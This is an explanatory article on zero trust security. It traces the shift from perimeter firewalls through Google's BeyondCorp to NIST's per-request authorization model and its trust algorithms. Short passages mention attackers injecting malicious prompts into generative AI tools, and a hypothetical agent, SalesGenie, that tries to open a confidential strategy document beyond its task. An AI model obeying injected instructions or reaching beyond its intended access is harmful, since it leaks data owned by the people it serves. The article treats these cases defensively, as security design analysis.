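# Zero trust architecture and per-request authorization for services and AI agents

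## Why did the trusted internal network stop being trusted?

Zero trust architecture is an approach to computer security that gives a request no extra trust because of where it comes from. Whether a laptop is at headquarters or in a hotel room, the person or program making the request has to prove its identity, and the system receiving the request has to check that the requester is allowed to do that particular thing. The name is slightly overstated, since every working system ends up trusting somebody. Zero trust removes only the trust that used to come automatically with a network connection.

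The standard text on the subject is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It asks designers to assume that an attacker is already present and to treat an organization's own network as no safer than any other. Before that, a generation of security staff had learned to treat the internal network as safer.

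### The perimeter and what lies behind it

Organizations have traditionally protected their internal networks with a perimeter. A firewall sits where the network meets the internet and blocks any connection its rules do not allow. The file servers, payroll system, source code repositories and printers behind it accept connections from one another fairly freely, because the firewall is supposed to have kept strangers out. Employees who work elsewhere use a virtual private network (VPN). Their laptop opens an encrypted tunnel to a gateway at the boundary, and once they log in, it can reach much of what it could reach from the office. The US government used the same design. Early versions of its Trusted Internet Connections programme required federal agencies to route outside traffic through a few monitored gateways, on the assumption that the network inside the boundary was trustworthy.

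A single login to a trusted internal network gives access to too much. Suppose an employee at a branch office opens a malicious attachment. The intruder now controls one unimportant laptop, but from it can scan the internal network, find a shared folder, read a maintenance script in which somebody left a password, and use that password on a database server that can't be reached from outside. Security engineers call this spread from one compromised system to others on the same network *lateral movement*. Rose and colleagues describe it as one of the biggest challenges for federal agencies. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) makes the same point about companies, where an attacker who gets through the perimeter can reach the privileged internal network relatively easily.

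Intruders move between systems much faster than defenders discover them. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, measures "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first access and the move to a second system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest took 27 seconds. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on the Google-owned firm's 2025 incident investigations, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. The two firms see different victims, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between half an hour and two weeks is too large for that to explain.

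By 2020, the typical enterprise also had no single identifiable boundary, according to Rose and colleagues, because it combined several internal networks, remote offices, travelling staff and rented cloud services. A firewall at headquarters does not protect an employee at home who uses an application in somebody else's data centre. Attackers also target the boundary equipment itself, and Mandiant (2026) lists previously unknown flaws in such devices among the openings they look for.

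### Checkpoints, identities and keys

Rose and colleagues explain the problem with an airport. Every passenger goes through one security checkpoint, then mixes in the terminal with other passengers, airport employees and aircrew, all of whom are considered trusted. NIST calls the boarding area an *implicit trust zone*, a space in which everyone is trusted at least to the level of the last checkpoint. The checkpoint can't control what happens behind it, so the only way to make its checks more specific is to move it closer to what it protects, which shrinks the zone. Airports add a second check at the gate, where staff scan a boarding pass that is valid for one flight, but the cabin is still an implicit trust zone. Zero trust designs also shrink these zones without eliminating them.

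The *subject* at a checkpoint is whoever or whatever asks for access, such as a clerk who opens a salary record or the backup program that copies the record at night. *Authentication* establishes who the subject is, as when the clerk types a password and confirms the login on a phone. *Authorization* determines what the subject is allowed to do. For instance, the clerk might be allowed to read salaries but not change them.

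NIST divides the checkpoint into two jobs. The *policy decision point* (PDP) decides whether to allow a request, for example by applying a rule that payroll clerks may read salary records from company laptops. The *policy enforcement point* (PEP) stands in the path of the request and carries out the decision. For example, a gateway in front of the payroll database drops a clerk's connection if the PDP has refused the request. In the perimeter model, both jobs happen at the edge of the network, usually once per login. *Per-request authorization* means both happen for every request.

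Programs cannot confirm a login on a phone, so they prove their identity with cryptography or a secret string. The cryptographic method uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the *private key* secret and gives the *public key* to anyone who wants it. A payroll server can sign a message with its private key, and a laptop can verify the signature with the server's public key. The laptop still needs to know whose public key it has. A *certificate* is a statement, signed by an authority that both sides accept, that a given public key belongs to a given name. For example, a web browser uses a certificate to confirm that a bank's site really belongs to the bank.

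A *bearer token* is the simpler alternative, a credential that works for anyone who holds it. If the backup program attaches a token to its requests and a thief finds the token in a log file, the thief can send the same requests and the payroll system will accept them. A thief who steals a certificate can't impersonate its owner without the private key, which the owner never has to send anywhere.

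### From black core to zero trust

The idea of zero trust predates the term. In the mid-2000s, engineers were planning the Global Information Grid, a network of networks for the US armed forces. According to Defense One's *Building a protective black core for the Global Information Grid* (2009), Tony DeSimone and Julie Tarr of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory compared two designs for its core. In a "striped" core, gateways along the route would decrypt and re-encrypt each packet, which helps routers prioritize traffic but leaves the data readable at every gateway. In a "black" core, packets would stay encrypted until they reached their destination. DeSimone and Tarr recommended the black core, which would let encrypted links between endpoints replace physically separate networks, so the Army and Navy would no longer need to build parallel ones.

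The armed forces were slow to deploy the black core because routers have trouble prioritizing urgent calls when they cannot read the encrypted packets, and satellite links depended on equipment that had to see the packet headers. By 2009 the black core was in use in some places but far from everywhere. Rose and colleagues count it as an ancestor of zero trust because it moved attention from the perimeter to the individual transaction. It supplied at most half of the idea, since encryption keeps outsiders from reading a request but somebody still has to decide whether the sender was entitled to make it.

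Companies arrived at a similar view by another route. In January 2004 a group of corporate security chiefs, who had been discussing the matter since the previous summer, founded the Jericho Forum at the offices of The Open Group, a standards consortium, in Reading, England. Its board came to include people from BP, Rolls-Royce, Royal Mail and Procter & Gamble, which is to say buyers of security products and not sellers. They coined the word "de-perimeterization" for what was happening to their networks. Howells, in *World without frontiers*, a magazine feature written two years later, sets out the three causes they gave:

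- Attacks travelled inside email and web traffic, which the firewall had to let through.
- Software vendors wrapped their own protocols in web traffic so that these would cross the boundary as well.
- Businesses that wanted to trade over the internet kept opening holes in the perimeter, and eventually went round it.

Paul Simmonds, a board member from the chemical company ICI, asked in Tech Monitor why a company should pay for an expensive firewall to protect the finance chief's secretary if the finance chief plugs a laptop into the network at the Hilton.

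The Jericho Forum's 2007 "commandments" allowed that boundary firewalls might go on providing basic protection, but held that individual systems and data would have to be capable of protecting themselves. Chris Hoff, a strategist at the security vendor Crossbeam Systems, told Howells that this was ordinary risk management under a long name. David Emm of the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab objected more practically that a gateway which blocks executable attachments stops many email worms before any user sees them. Simmonds answered that a flawed firewall adds complexity and no security, but that argument doesn't apply to firewalls that work. Emm has turned out to be largely right about what organizations would do. In 2020, Rose and colleagues still expected most of them to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter security.

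On 12 January 2010, Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that the company had detected a targeted attack from China on its corporate infrastructure in mid-December, and that the intruders had stolen intellectual property. The attack, which became known as Operation Aurora, also targeted at least twenty other large companies in finance, technology, media and chemicals. Google believed that a primary goal was to access the email of Chinese human rights activists, and that the intruders had largely failed, reaching two Gmail accounts and seeing subject lines and account details but no message text. According to Berkman Klein Center's *Aurora*, the security company McAfee thought the intruders mainly wanted the companies' source code repositories, which typically sit deep inside the perimeter.

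Google's announcement does not describe how the intruders moved from one internal system to the next, so on its own it is weak evidence about lateral movement. But Google did conclude from the attack that its own defences were inadequate. It had already changed its architecture by the time it announced the attack, and twelve years later its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, still described it at a security conference as a case where Google "got it wrong" (Walker, 2022).

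That September, John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, introduced the name "Zero Trust Model" in a report for security managers, although Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* dates the concept to 2009. The report, *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010), took its title from an old saying in the trade that a network should be like an M&M, with a hard crunchy outside and a soft chewy centre. Firewalls of the time came with one port labelled "trusted" and another labelled "untrusted", and Kindervag argued that nobody could tell any longer which cable belonged in which port. Kindervag proposed that security staff treat all traffic as untrusted, secure every access to a resource regardless of location, give each user the least privilege the job requires, and inspect and log everything.

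Kindervag's leading example was an insider. Philip Cummings worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to the American credit bureaus, and had access to its clients' passwords and subscription codes. A criminal group offered him $60 for each credit report. Cummings left the job in 2000, but his partners kept downloading reports until 2002 on a laptop he had set up. In all, they stole about 30,000 identities. The credit bureaus never noticed the theft, which Ford Motor Credit discovered when it looked into its bills and complaints from victims.

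The case is a strong argument against trusting insiders but a weaker one for checking every request. The thieves apparently presented credentials that still worked, so checking only whether the credentials were valid would have let them in 30,000 times. Least privilege and having someone read the logs would have helped more. Rose and colleagues concede more generally that an attacker with a human resources employee's credentials and computer may still be able to open the employee database.

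In October 2013, Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced for The Open Group that the Jericho Forum would close because de-perimeterization was now an established fact. It may have been established as an idea, but fourteen months later Ward and Beyer wrote that virtually every company still used firewalls to enforce a perimeter. Their paper explained how Google was giving up its own perimeter with a design named BeyondCorp.

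### Subjects that are not people

The early writers mostly had human intruders and employees in mind, like Cummings, but programs hold credentials too. A web shop's checkout service logs in to the payment service, a script logs in to the database every night to make a backup, and an AI agent, meaning a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, may log in to a mailbox, a calendar and a code repository during one task. US government documents call such subjects *non-person entities*. To an intruder, their credentials are as useful as an employee's, and sometimes more useful, because a program often authenticates with only a stored string.

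Organizations have a great many machine identities, though nobody has a reliable count. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) estimates that there are 109 for every human identity, 79 of them AI agents. The estimate comes from a survey of 2,930 security decision makers that the research firm Vanson Bourne conducted in March and April 2026. Palo Alto Networks paid for the survey and sells a product for managing these identities, and the ratio reflects what managers reported, not an inventory of accounts. In another vendor's survey, described in Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure*, nearly half of organizations were above 100 to 1 and some sectors were at 500 to 1. The ratios probably vary so widely because respondents differ in what they count as an identity. It is less doubtful that the number of machine identities is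 growing. In a 2026 survey of more than 500 security professionals by the SANS Institute, a training and research body, 76% reported growth in non-human identities and 74% said that their organizations already used AI agents or automations that need credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*.

These surveys group services and AI agents together, but an agent's requests are harder to predict. Barring a bug or a break-in, a checkout service makes only the requests its programmers wrote, such as charging a card or recording an order, and never has reason to read the salary table. An administrator can write those few requests into a policy and refuse everything else. An AI agent works out its requests as it goes, based on its instructions and whatever emails, web pages and files it reads, some of which a stranger may have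 written.

In 2020, Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker might trick an automated administration tool into doing something the attacker had no right to do, though they called this a theoretical possibility. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that in 2025 attackers injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organizations. An AI agent misled in this way still has valid credentials, and it may well be allowed to have what it requests. Engineers developed zero trust for employees and for programs whose code determines what they request. It is an open question whether it also works for an agent whose next request depends on the last thing it read.

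## How did Google let employees work without a trusted network?

Google's BeyondCorp system lets employees use internal applications from any network without a VPN. Operation Aurora had given the company a reason to distrust its own network, but *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) also lists more ordinary reasons for the change. Employees worked from hotels and buses and had to start the VPN each time, which was tolerable on a laptop and worse on a phone. Some internal services had already moved to other companies' data centres. Contractors in Google's offices needed only a few systems, but the office network connected them to many more. By 2011 Google had decided to rethink the arrangement.

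For each request, BeyondCorp checks who the employee is and what device they are using. Ward and Beyer add that the device must be a *managed device*, one that the company bought and maintains, so an employee with the right password can't get access from a personal laptop.

### One request from a café

Suppose an engineer in a café uses a Google laptop to open codereview.corp.google.com, where engineers comment on and approve changes to source code. This public address leads to the *access proxy*, a group of servers on the open internet that receives requests for Google's internal web applications.

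The café's Wi-Fi may cause trouble before the request gets that far. A browser extension on the laptop sends corporate traffic to the proxy, but it has to download its routing rules first, and it can't do so while the café is still showing its own login page. Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues (2017), in *BeyondCorp 5*, describe the fix. The extension requests a web page that is always empty, and if anything else comes back, it alerts the engineer, who switches it off until they have logged in to the café's network. After that:

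1. The laptop connects to the access proxy and presents its device certificate. The matching private key ideally sits in a security chip inside the laptop, so that a thief can't copy it to another machine.
2. The proxy has no evidence yet of who is at the keyboard, so it sends the browser to the *single sign-on* system, a central login page for Google's applications.
3. The engineer enters a password and confirms the login with a second factor. The single sign-on system issues a short-lived token and returns the browser to the proxy.
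4. The *access control engine* applies the rule for this application. It checks that the engineer belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is a managed device in good standing, and that both have a high enough level of trust.
5. If every check succeeds, the proxy passes the request to the *back end*, the server that runs the code review application. If any check fails, the proxy refuses the request.

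The access control engine is the policy decision point here, and the proxy is the enforcement point. When the engineer clicks on another change, the engine runs its checks again. The proxy already has the certificate and the token, so the engineer doesn't have to log in again and will notice the checks only if something has changed, for instance if Google has removed the engineer from the engineering group.

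By default, Google lets full-time employees on managed devices use an application, and each application's owner can add a rule to that default. Ward and Beyer give the example of a finance application open only to finance staff on managed, non-engineering devices. A rule can also cover part of an application, so that reading a bug report has looser access requirements than changing one.

### What happens when a laptop misses a patch

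Before BeyondCorp, Google treated a device certificate as proof that the device was trustworthy. According to Google (2019), if the company renewed certificates once a year, a new security requirement could take a year to reach every laptop. Google could restrict a laptop that fell short only by revoking its certificate, which cut it off completely. In BeyondCorp, the certificate only identifies the laptop, and Google looks up whether to trust it in a database.

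Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in *Design to Deployment at Google*, call this database the *device inventory service*. It combines data from more than 15 sources. Some automatically report facts such as a device's operating system version, installed software and last security scan. IT staff enter other facts by hand, such as who owns the device. The service typically took in about three million changes a day, and by 2016 it had collected billions of them, totaling more than 80 terabytes.

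A program called the *trust inferer* reads each device's record and assigns the device to a *trust tier*. Every application has a minimum tier, and a device can open the application only if its own tier is at least that high. To reach a high tier, a laptop might need an encrypted disk, working management software, the latest security patches and a record in which the different sources agree. Osborn and colleagues describe how access might shrink as a laptop's condition gets worse:

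| Condition of the laptop | What it can reach |
|---|---|
| Fully up to date | Applications at every tier, if the user may use them |
| Missing some non-critical patches | Some business applications |
| Missing a critical patch, or infected according to its antivirus software | Repair services only |
| Known to be lost or stolen | Nothing |

If the engineer's laptop goes unused for a month and misses some minor updates, its trust tier may drop by one. The engineer then loses access to the code review application, which requires the highest tier, even though the password and the laptop's certificate are still valid. Less sensitive applications stay open. The engineer would probably get some warning first. King, Janosko and colleagues (2018) say in *Building a Healthy Fleet* that Google allows a grace period for non-critical patches before it reduces access.

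An untrusted laptop needs repair software from Google's repository to become trusted, but the repository is itself a sensitive system. King and colleagues solved this with an intermediate state, "Identified", for devices that the company recognizes but doesn't currently trust. These devices can download repair software from part of the repository and nothing else.

More tiers allow more precise rules, but Google found that too many tiers confused people. It started with four. Employees choose the tier for their own device, and they couldn't work out which one would give them access to everything they needed. Google removed one of the middle tiers and kept Untrusted, Basic Access and Highly-Privileged Access.

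The trust inferer recalculates a device's tier when the device's record changes or the device stops reporting, then sends the result to the proxy and the other gateways. A per-request check therefore relies partly on this stored tier rather than a new examination of the device. Updates usually take less than a second, but they can take several minutes when the inventory has to poll a source for changes. Calculating tiers in advance also let Google block phones that might have been vulnerable to Stagefright, a flaw in Android, before they made any requests.

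BeyondCorp's weak point is the quality of its device data. One system identifies a laptop by its asset number, another by its disk's serial number and a third by its network card's address, and a repair technician may have swapped the disk. Staff also mistype things. In BeyondCorp, an inventory error can stop somebody from working, rather than just causing a bookkeeping problem. Osborn and colleagues warn that mismatched data about a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of their applications. A useful side effect of making the records more accurate was that the share of devices with the latest security patches rose.

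### Coarse rules at the proxy, fine ones behind it

Google put coarse rules, such as "devices at a low tier may not submit source code" or "vendors in this group may use that application", into the access proxy. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) explains that Google decided against connecting every application to the trust inferer and having each one enforce company policy itself, because this would have slowed the launch of new products and changes to old ones.

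The proxy isn't suited to finer decisions, such as whether a particular person may modify a particular record, because these depend on what is inside the application. Each back end therefore keeps its own checks for them. In the café example, the proxy decides whether the engineer may use the code review application, and the application can decide whether the engineer may approve a change to a particular project. Cittadini and colleagues found little duplication between the two sets of rules.

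The main benefit of central rules was speed in an emergency. When Google learned of a previously unknown flaw in third-party plugins that came with its Chrome browser, the security staff wrote one rule that sent anyone with an outdated browser to a page of update instructions. The rule was in force across the company within 30 minutes. Without the proxy, every application's team would have had to make the change. The proxy also gives investigators a single log of all requests. But a faulty central rule takes effect just as quickly as a correct one, so engineers need to be able to reverse rules quickly. Google also built ways to repair the proxy that don't depend on it.

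This division of labour fails if an intruder can send a request straight to a back end, because the back end does not itself check the device. The proxy and the back end therefore authenticate each other cryptographically and encrypt their traffic, using an internal Google framework called LOAS (Low Overhead Authentication System). The back end can then verify that a request came through the proxy and rely on information the proxy adds to it, such as the laptop's trust level. For example, it can show less detail to a less trusted device. The proxy removes the engineer's login credential before forwarding the request, so that an intruder who has taken over one back end can't collect credentials there and use them to open other applications.

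### Moving a company off its own network

Google had to introduce all this while tens of thousands of people were using the old network. It considered closing the old network to one application at a time, but Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017), in *Migrating to BeyondCorp*, judged that this would be hard to coordinate and likely to interrupt people's work. Google instead built a second, *unprivileged* network inside its offices and gradually moved devices onto it. From this network, a laptop can reach the internet and a few basic services, but it can reach internal applications only through the access proxy or another gateway, just as it would in a café. When a laptop connects, the network equipment reads its device certificate and puts unrecognized devices on a guest or repair network.

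Google's difficulty was predicting whose work would break on the new network. It sampled traffic through its network equipment to find applications that depended on the old network, and found some services that it had supposedly shut down. It also installed a simulator on employees' computers that checked their traffic against the new network's rules. The simulator could either record the connections that the new network would have refused, without blocking them, or enforce the rules and block them. Employees could switch it from enforcement back to logging.

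According to Ward and Beyer, a device became a candidate if more than 99.9% of its traffic over 30 days complied with the new rules, and above 99.99% Google turned on the blocking. A device that got through another 30 days with blocking on was ready to move. Once the browser-based applications were behind the proxy, this automatic process moved more than half of all devices within a year. The preparation had taken far longer, including several years to install the system that checks certificates when a device connects.

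Peck and colleagues report that BeyondCorp at first accounted for 0.8% of the problems that reached Google's technical support, and later for 0.3%, and that it caused 30% fewer support issues than comparable internal changes. These figures are good evidence that the migration went smoothly for the people who migrated, but weaker evidence about employees with the most awkward software, many of whom had exemptions and stayed on the old network.

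Even so, the proxy returned about 12 million "access denied" pages a day in 2017, according to Escobedo and colleagues. That would be nearly 50 a day for each of the roughly 250,000 computers Google managed around that time, so many of the refusals probably came from background programs or from strangers who had found the proxy on the internet. An experienced engineer could need several minutes to explain a single refusal. Google built a website that explains refusals automatically and tells the employee, for example, which group to join. The explanations would also help an attacker, so the site gives less detail to people and devices with less access.

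### Software that doesn't speak web

Google built the access proxy on its web servers, and most of its internal applications run in a browser, which Peck and colleagues admit is unusual. Everything else required a workaround. For SSH, the standard way to operate another computer by typed commands, engineers wrapped the traffic in web requests so that the proxy could check the device. For purchased programs that couldn't present a certificate or expected a direct connection to their server, Google set up encrypted tunnels.

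Remote desktop software, which shows the screen of a distant computer, was too sensitive to delay for all its traffic to go through the proxy. Cittadini and colleagues had the proxy authorize each session when it begins, after which the two computers communicate without it. This is a reasonable compromise, but the proxy doesn't check each request.

Exceptions were the hardest part to finish. Osborn and colleagues had given each one an owner and an expiry date. Escobedo and colleagues expected to switch off the VPN eventually, so an automatic process looked for VPN users who had gone 45 days without opening anything that required it, and withdrew their access after further warnings. But *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) reports that managers lost interest after the successful first rollout, and Google shut down the system that had been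 finding incompatible software. Full-time employees could grant themselves an exception from a list, and the number of people who relied on one grew. The groups using exceptions ranged from dozens to thousands of people, including some in financial operations and physical security.

The Covid pandemic then closed the offices, the only places where the old privileged network existed. Many of these teams moved to the VPN that BeyondCorp was supposed to replace. Gonçalves and colleagues defend this as a step forward because the VPN at least had known rules and owners. They later replaced part of it with a narrower version that connects each user only to specified servers, but some uses of the old VPN remained in 2023. Gonçalves and O'Malley (2019), in the fourth part of *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, had already conceded that some privileged network access will probably always be necessary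 to maintain the network and to get in during an outage. Google needed more than a decade to get this far, even with browser-based applications and its own engineers, so a company that runs mostly bought-in software will probably need more exceptions.

### A person and a managed device

BeyondCorp moves trust from the network to the laptop. King and colleagues call Google's devices "the new perimeter". An intruder who runs a program on a healthy laptop while its owner is logged in may be able to send requests that satisfy every rule at the proxy. The company can reduce that risk by patching its laptops and watching for odd behaviour, which is why so much of BeyondCorp consists of device management.

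An AI agent working for an employee can satisfy the same rules without any break-in. In *Beyond Zero*, Valente and Zalewski (2026), who work on security at Google's parent company Alphabet, write that BeyondCorp assumed that users were humans acting at human speed and that the application was the right unit to protect. They imagine an agent called SalesGenie that may read sales reports but tries to open a confidential strategy document in Google Drive. The BeyondCorp check allows the request because the agent and the employee who prompted it both have valid certificates and permission to read sales reports.

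The example is a little unfair to BeyondCorp. Its designers left decisions about individual documents to the back end, where a document with tight permissions would have stayed closed. But Valente and Zalewski also consider ordinary permissions too coarse. They propose judging each action on each document, taking into account what the employee is supposed to be working on. Adkins and Ramamoorthy report in *Going Beyond Zero* (2026) that early internal versions have improved Google's detection of access abuse, but they give no figures.

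SalesGenie has an employee behind it, but a program that downloads security updates to a laptop at night has only a managed device. Cittadini and colleagues turn off the user check for such a program, so its access depends on the device alone. A payment service in a data centre has neither an employee at a keyboard nor a company laptop. Gonçalves and O'Malley note that traffic between servers in Google's production data centres does not necessarily rely on BeyondCorp, and Google developed a separate design for it, BeyondProd.

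## How does NIST's zero trust architecture decide on a request?

Google designed BeyondCorp around its own laptops and web applications. NIST wanted a description that any federal agency could apply to its existing equipment, so *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207) prescribes no particular products. It describes in general terms what should happen between a request and the answer, and leaves the settings to each organization.

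Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of ideas for enforcing "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owner regards as compromised. The aim is to minimize uncertainty in these decisions, since no design can eliminate it. A zero trust *architecture* is an organization's plan for applying these ideas. In Breaking Defense's *Delving deeper into zero trust with NIST scientists* (2021), co-author Oliver Borchert warns that nobody can buy zero trust as a single off-the-shelf product.

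### The seven tenets

Many definitions of zero trust describe what it removes, usually the big firewall. Rose and colleagues instead list seven things it should contain:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect. This includes rented cloud applications, and it can include employees' own phones.
2. All communication is secure, whether it crosses the office network or the internet.
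3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege that the task needs.
4. The policy takes current conditions into account, such as the state of the device, the time of day and the subject's recent behaviour.
5. The organization monitors the security of all its devices and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication and authorization come before access, and the organization keeps re-evaluating the subject while access continues.
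7. The organization collects as much information as it can about its devices, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal and accept that an organization may not fully implement all of them. They also limit them to an organization's own work and its work with partners. An organization can't require anonymous visitors to its public website to install the latest patches.

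### One request, two planes

NIST divides the policy decision point into two components. The *policy engine* decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access, and logs the decision. The *policy administrator* carries out the decision by instructing the enforcement points to open or close a connection. Some products combine the two, but distinguishing them makes a request easier to follow.

The components communicate on a *control plane*, which carries decisions and configuration. The organization's own data, such as a personnel record sent to a laptop, travels on a separate *data plane*. Ordinary laptops and servers have no direct access to the network that the policy engine and policy administrator use, so an intruder who takes over a laptop can't attack the policy engine directly. The enforcement points need access to both planes.

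Suppose a clerk in human resources wants to open the personnel database from a company laptop. The laptop runs a device agent, a program that handles its connections, and a gateway sits in front of the database. The agent and the gateway together form the enforcement point.

1. The device agent takes the clerk's request and forwards it to the policy administrator.
2. The policy administrator passes it to the policy engine, which evaluates it against the organization's policy and what it knows about the clerk and the laptop.
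3. If the engine approves, the policy administrator configures a channel between the device agent and the gateway. It may send them a network address, a port number and an encryption key for the session.
4. The device agent and the gateway connect over the data plane, and the clerk can open records.
5. The connection closes when the clerk finishes. The policy administrator can also close it early, for example if the session times out or the clerk fails to authenticate again.

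If the engine denies the request, the laptop never gets a connection to the database. The laptop may not even be able to detect the database, which makes it harder for an intruder to find targets by scanning the network.

Other arrangements give up some of this protection for convenience. BeyondCorp's access proxy resembles what NIST calls a *resource portal*, a single gateway that requires no special software on the laptop. A portal suits contractors and personal devices, but the organization can inspect a device only while it is connected, and attackers can find the portal and try to overload it. For old systems that can't each have their own gateway, NIST allows one gateway in front of a whole data centre. The implicit trust zone then covers the whole data centre, which is quite close to the perimeter that zero trust is supposed to replace.

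### Per request, per session or "sometime recently"

Once connected, the clerk might read 200 records in a morning. SP 800-207 allows the policy engine to make one decision for all of them or a separate decision for each. Its definition of zero trust uses the words "per-request", but its third tenet grants access "on a per-session basis". The same tenet adds that trust may have been evaluated only "sometime recently", not directly before the session or transaction.

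The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose the clerk passes every check at 9:00, but at 9:10 an administrator withdraws the clerk's access to the database because the clerk is changing departments.

| How often the engine decides | What the clerk can still do after 9:10 |
|---|---|
| At each request | Nothing, because the engine refuses the next record |
| At the start of each session | Keep reading until the session ends or something triggers a new check |
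| "Sometime recently" | Possibly open a new session at 9:20, on the strength of the 9:00 check |

Rose and colleagues give no figure for "recently". BeyondCorp's stored device tiers are a mild example of the looser reading.

The sixth tenet narrows the gap by calling for continual monitoring, with possible new checks during a session. The trigger can be a timer, a request for a new resource, an attempt to modify a resource or unusual activity. But each organization chooses its own triggers, balancing security against usability and cost. An organization could claim to follow NIST whether it rechecks the clerk at every record or every eight hours.

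All three readings require at least that permission to use one resource never automatically gives access to another, so the clerk's session with the personnel database doesn't extend to the payroll system. Even the loosest reading therefore improves on a traditional VPN, but it offers less protection inside a large resource, where one approved session may expose thousands of records.

The stricter reading fits the rest of the document better. Rose and colleagues warn organizations not to assume that all of a subject's later requests are equally valid because the subject has logged in. They probably left room for sessions because many products make their decisions when a connection opens, as in the clerk's case. A buyer who wants per-request authorization should ask a vendor exactly when the policy engine runs, since "zero trust" can describe products that decide per request or per connection.

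### What goes into the decision

The *trust algorithm* is the process by which the policy engine reaches its decision. It draws on five kinds of information:

- **The access request.** This identifies the resource the clerk wants, and it can include the laptop's operating system version and the program making the request.
- **The subject database.** This holds the clerk's identity, attributes and privileges, and in some designs a history of past behaviour.
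- **The asset database.** This records the known state of the laptop, which the engine compares with what it can observe.
- **The resource's requirements.** The personnel database might demand a second login factor or refuse connections from abroad.
- **Threat intelligence.** These are reports of new attacks and malware, often from an outside service.

Organizations can combine this information in two ways. A *criteria-based* algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition on a list. Google's rule for its code review application works like this. A *score-based* algorithm multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and grants access if the total exceeds the resource's threshold.

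NIST gives no sample weights, so suppose the organization rates identity, device and behaviour from 0 to 1. The clerk logged in with a second factor, so identity gets 1.0. The laptop is missing some patches, so device gets 0.6. The request comes at 8 p.m., which is unusual for this clerk, so behaviour gets 0.5.

| Input | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
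| Device | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Behaviour | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **0.78** |

If the database requires 0.70 for reading and 0.85 for writing, the clerk can read records but can't change them. Installing the patches would raise the device value to 1.0 and the total to 0.90, and the clerk could then change records, even in the evening. A criteria-based rule that required a fully patched laptop would have blocked the original request.

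A score is flexible, but it lets a high value for one input compensate for a very low value for another. If an intruder uses the clerk's own laptop, fully patched and already logged in, identity and device both get 1.0. Even if the intruder's behaviour is strange enough to get 0, the total is 0.80, which is enough to read every record. With these weights, suspicious behaviour alone can't stop a reader who scores 1.0 on the other two inputs. The organization could fix this by giving behaviour more weight or by setting a minimum value for it, which would amount to a criterion.

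Administrators can find such gaps only if they know the weights, which may be part of a vendor's proprietary algorithm, as Rose and colleagues note. Rose and colleagues also expect a "tuning" phase in which the engine refuses legitimate requests and administrators adjust the settings. During this phase, administrators may be tempted to keep lowering thresholds until users stop complaining.

### The hundredth personnel record

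The other choice is between a *singular* algorithm, which evaluates each request by itself, and a *contextual* algorithm, which also considers the subject's recent history. This choice is separate from the one between criteria and scores, so an organization can calculate a score for each request without considering earlier ones.

Rose and colleagues illustrate the difference with a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records in a working day. If the number suddenly passes 100, a contextual algorithm may raise an alert, because someone may be using the employee's account to copy the database. A singular algorithm would not detect this, because it doesn't track the total and nothing else is suspicious. Request 101 comes with the same valid identity, healthy laptop and permission as request 1.

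Keeping a total makes the system more complicated, because the policy engine has to store information about every subject and the enforcement points have to report what each subject does. This can slow decisions and cause false alarms, for example when the employee has to check every file before an audit. Rose and colleagues warn that prompting people to log in again during their normal work makes the system harder to use.

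In the personnel example, 100 records may already be gone by the time the alert goes off, and a patient intruder could avoid the alert altogether. If the employee opens 30 records a day, an intruder using the same account can open 60 more without reaching the limit, or 1,200 in 20 working days. Rose and colleagues suggest that a contextual algorithm can help even against an attacker who stays close to the normal pattern, but a simple daily limit would not. Detecting that attacker would take a more detailed model of the employee's work, such as which departments' records they usually open, and a more detailed model will probably raise more false alarms.

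### Attacks on the decision itself

Every connection depends on the policy engine and policy administrator, so an intruder who controls them can approve connections that the policy forbids. For example, Rose and colleagues describe a compromised policy administrator that lets in a subverted personal device. A person with legitimate administrative access can do similar damage by changing a rule without approval or by making a mistake. Rose and colleagues recommend monitoring both components closely and logging and auditing every configuration change. An outage is also a danger, because an unreachable policy engine can't approve any connections.

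The information used to make access decisions is also valuable to intruders. An intruder can use the access rules to find which accounts can open the data they want, and stored traffic records to help map the organization's systems. Rose and colleagues therefore recommend protecting this information with the most restrictive access policies and allowing access only from dedicated administrator accounts.

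An intruder with an employee's credentials and laptop may not need to attack the policy engine, because it will approve requests within the employee's normal range. Zero trust still limits the damage, since the stolen account can't open resources outside the employee's permissions. But Rose and colleagues expect attackers to respond by targeting accounts that already have access to what they want. They suggest requiring a second login factor to reduce this risk, but expect attackers to put more effort into stealing those factors too.

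Attackers can also look for systems that the organization hasn't converted yet, and Rose and colleagues expect most organizations to have some "for an indefinite period". An organization that already has a network can rarely build a zero trust one from scratch, so Rose and colleagues recommend converting one business process at a time, starting with one whose failure wouldn't disrupt everybody. An administrator can first run the new rules in a reporting mode that lets most requests through and records what the policy would have decided, much as Google did with its traffic simulator.

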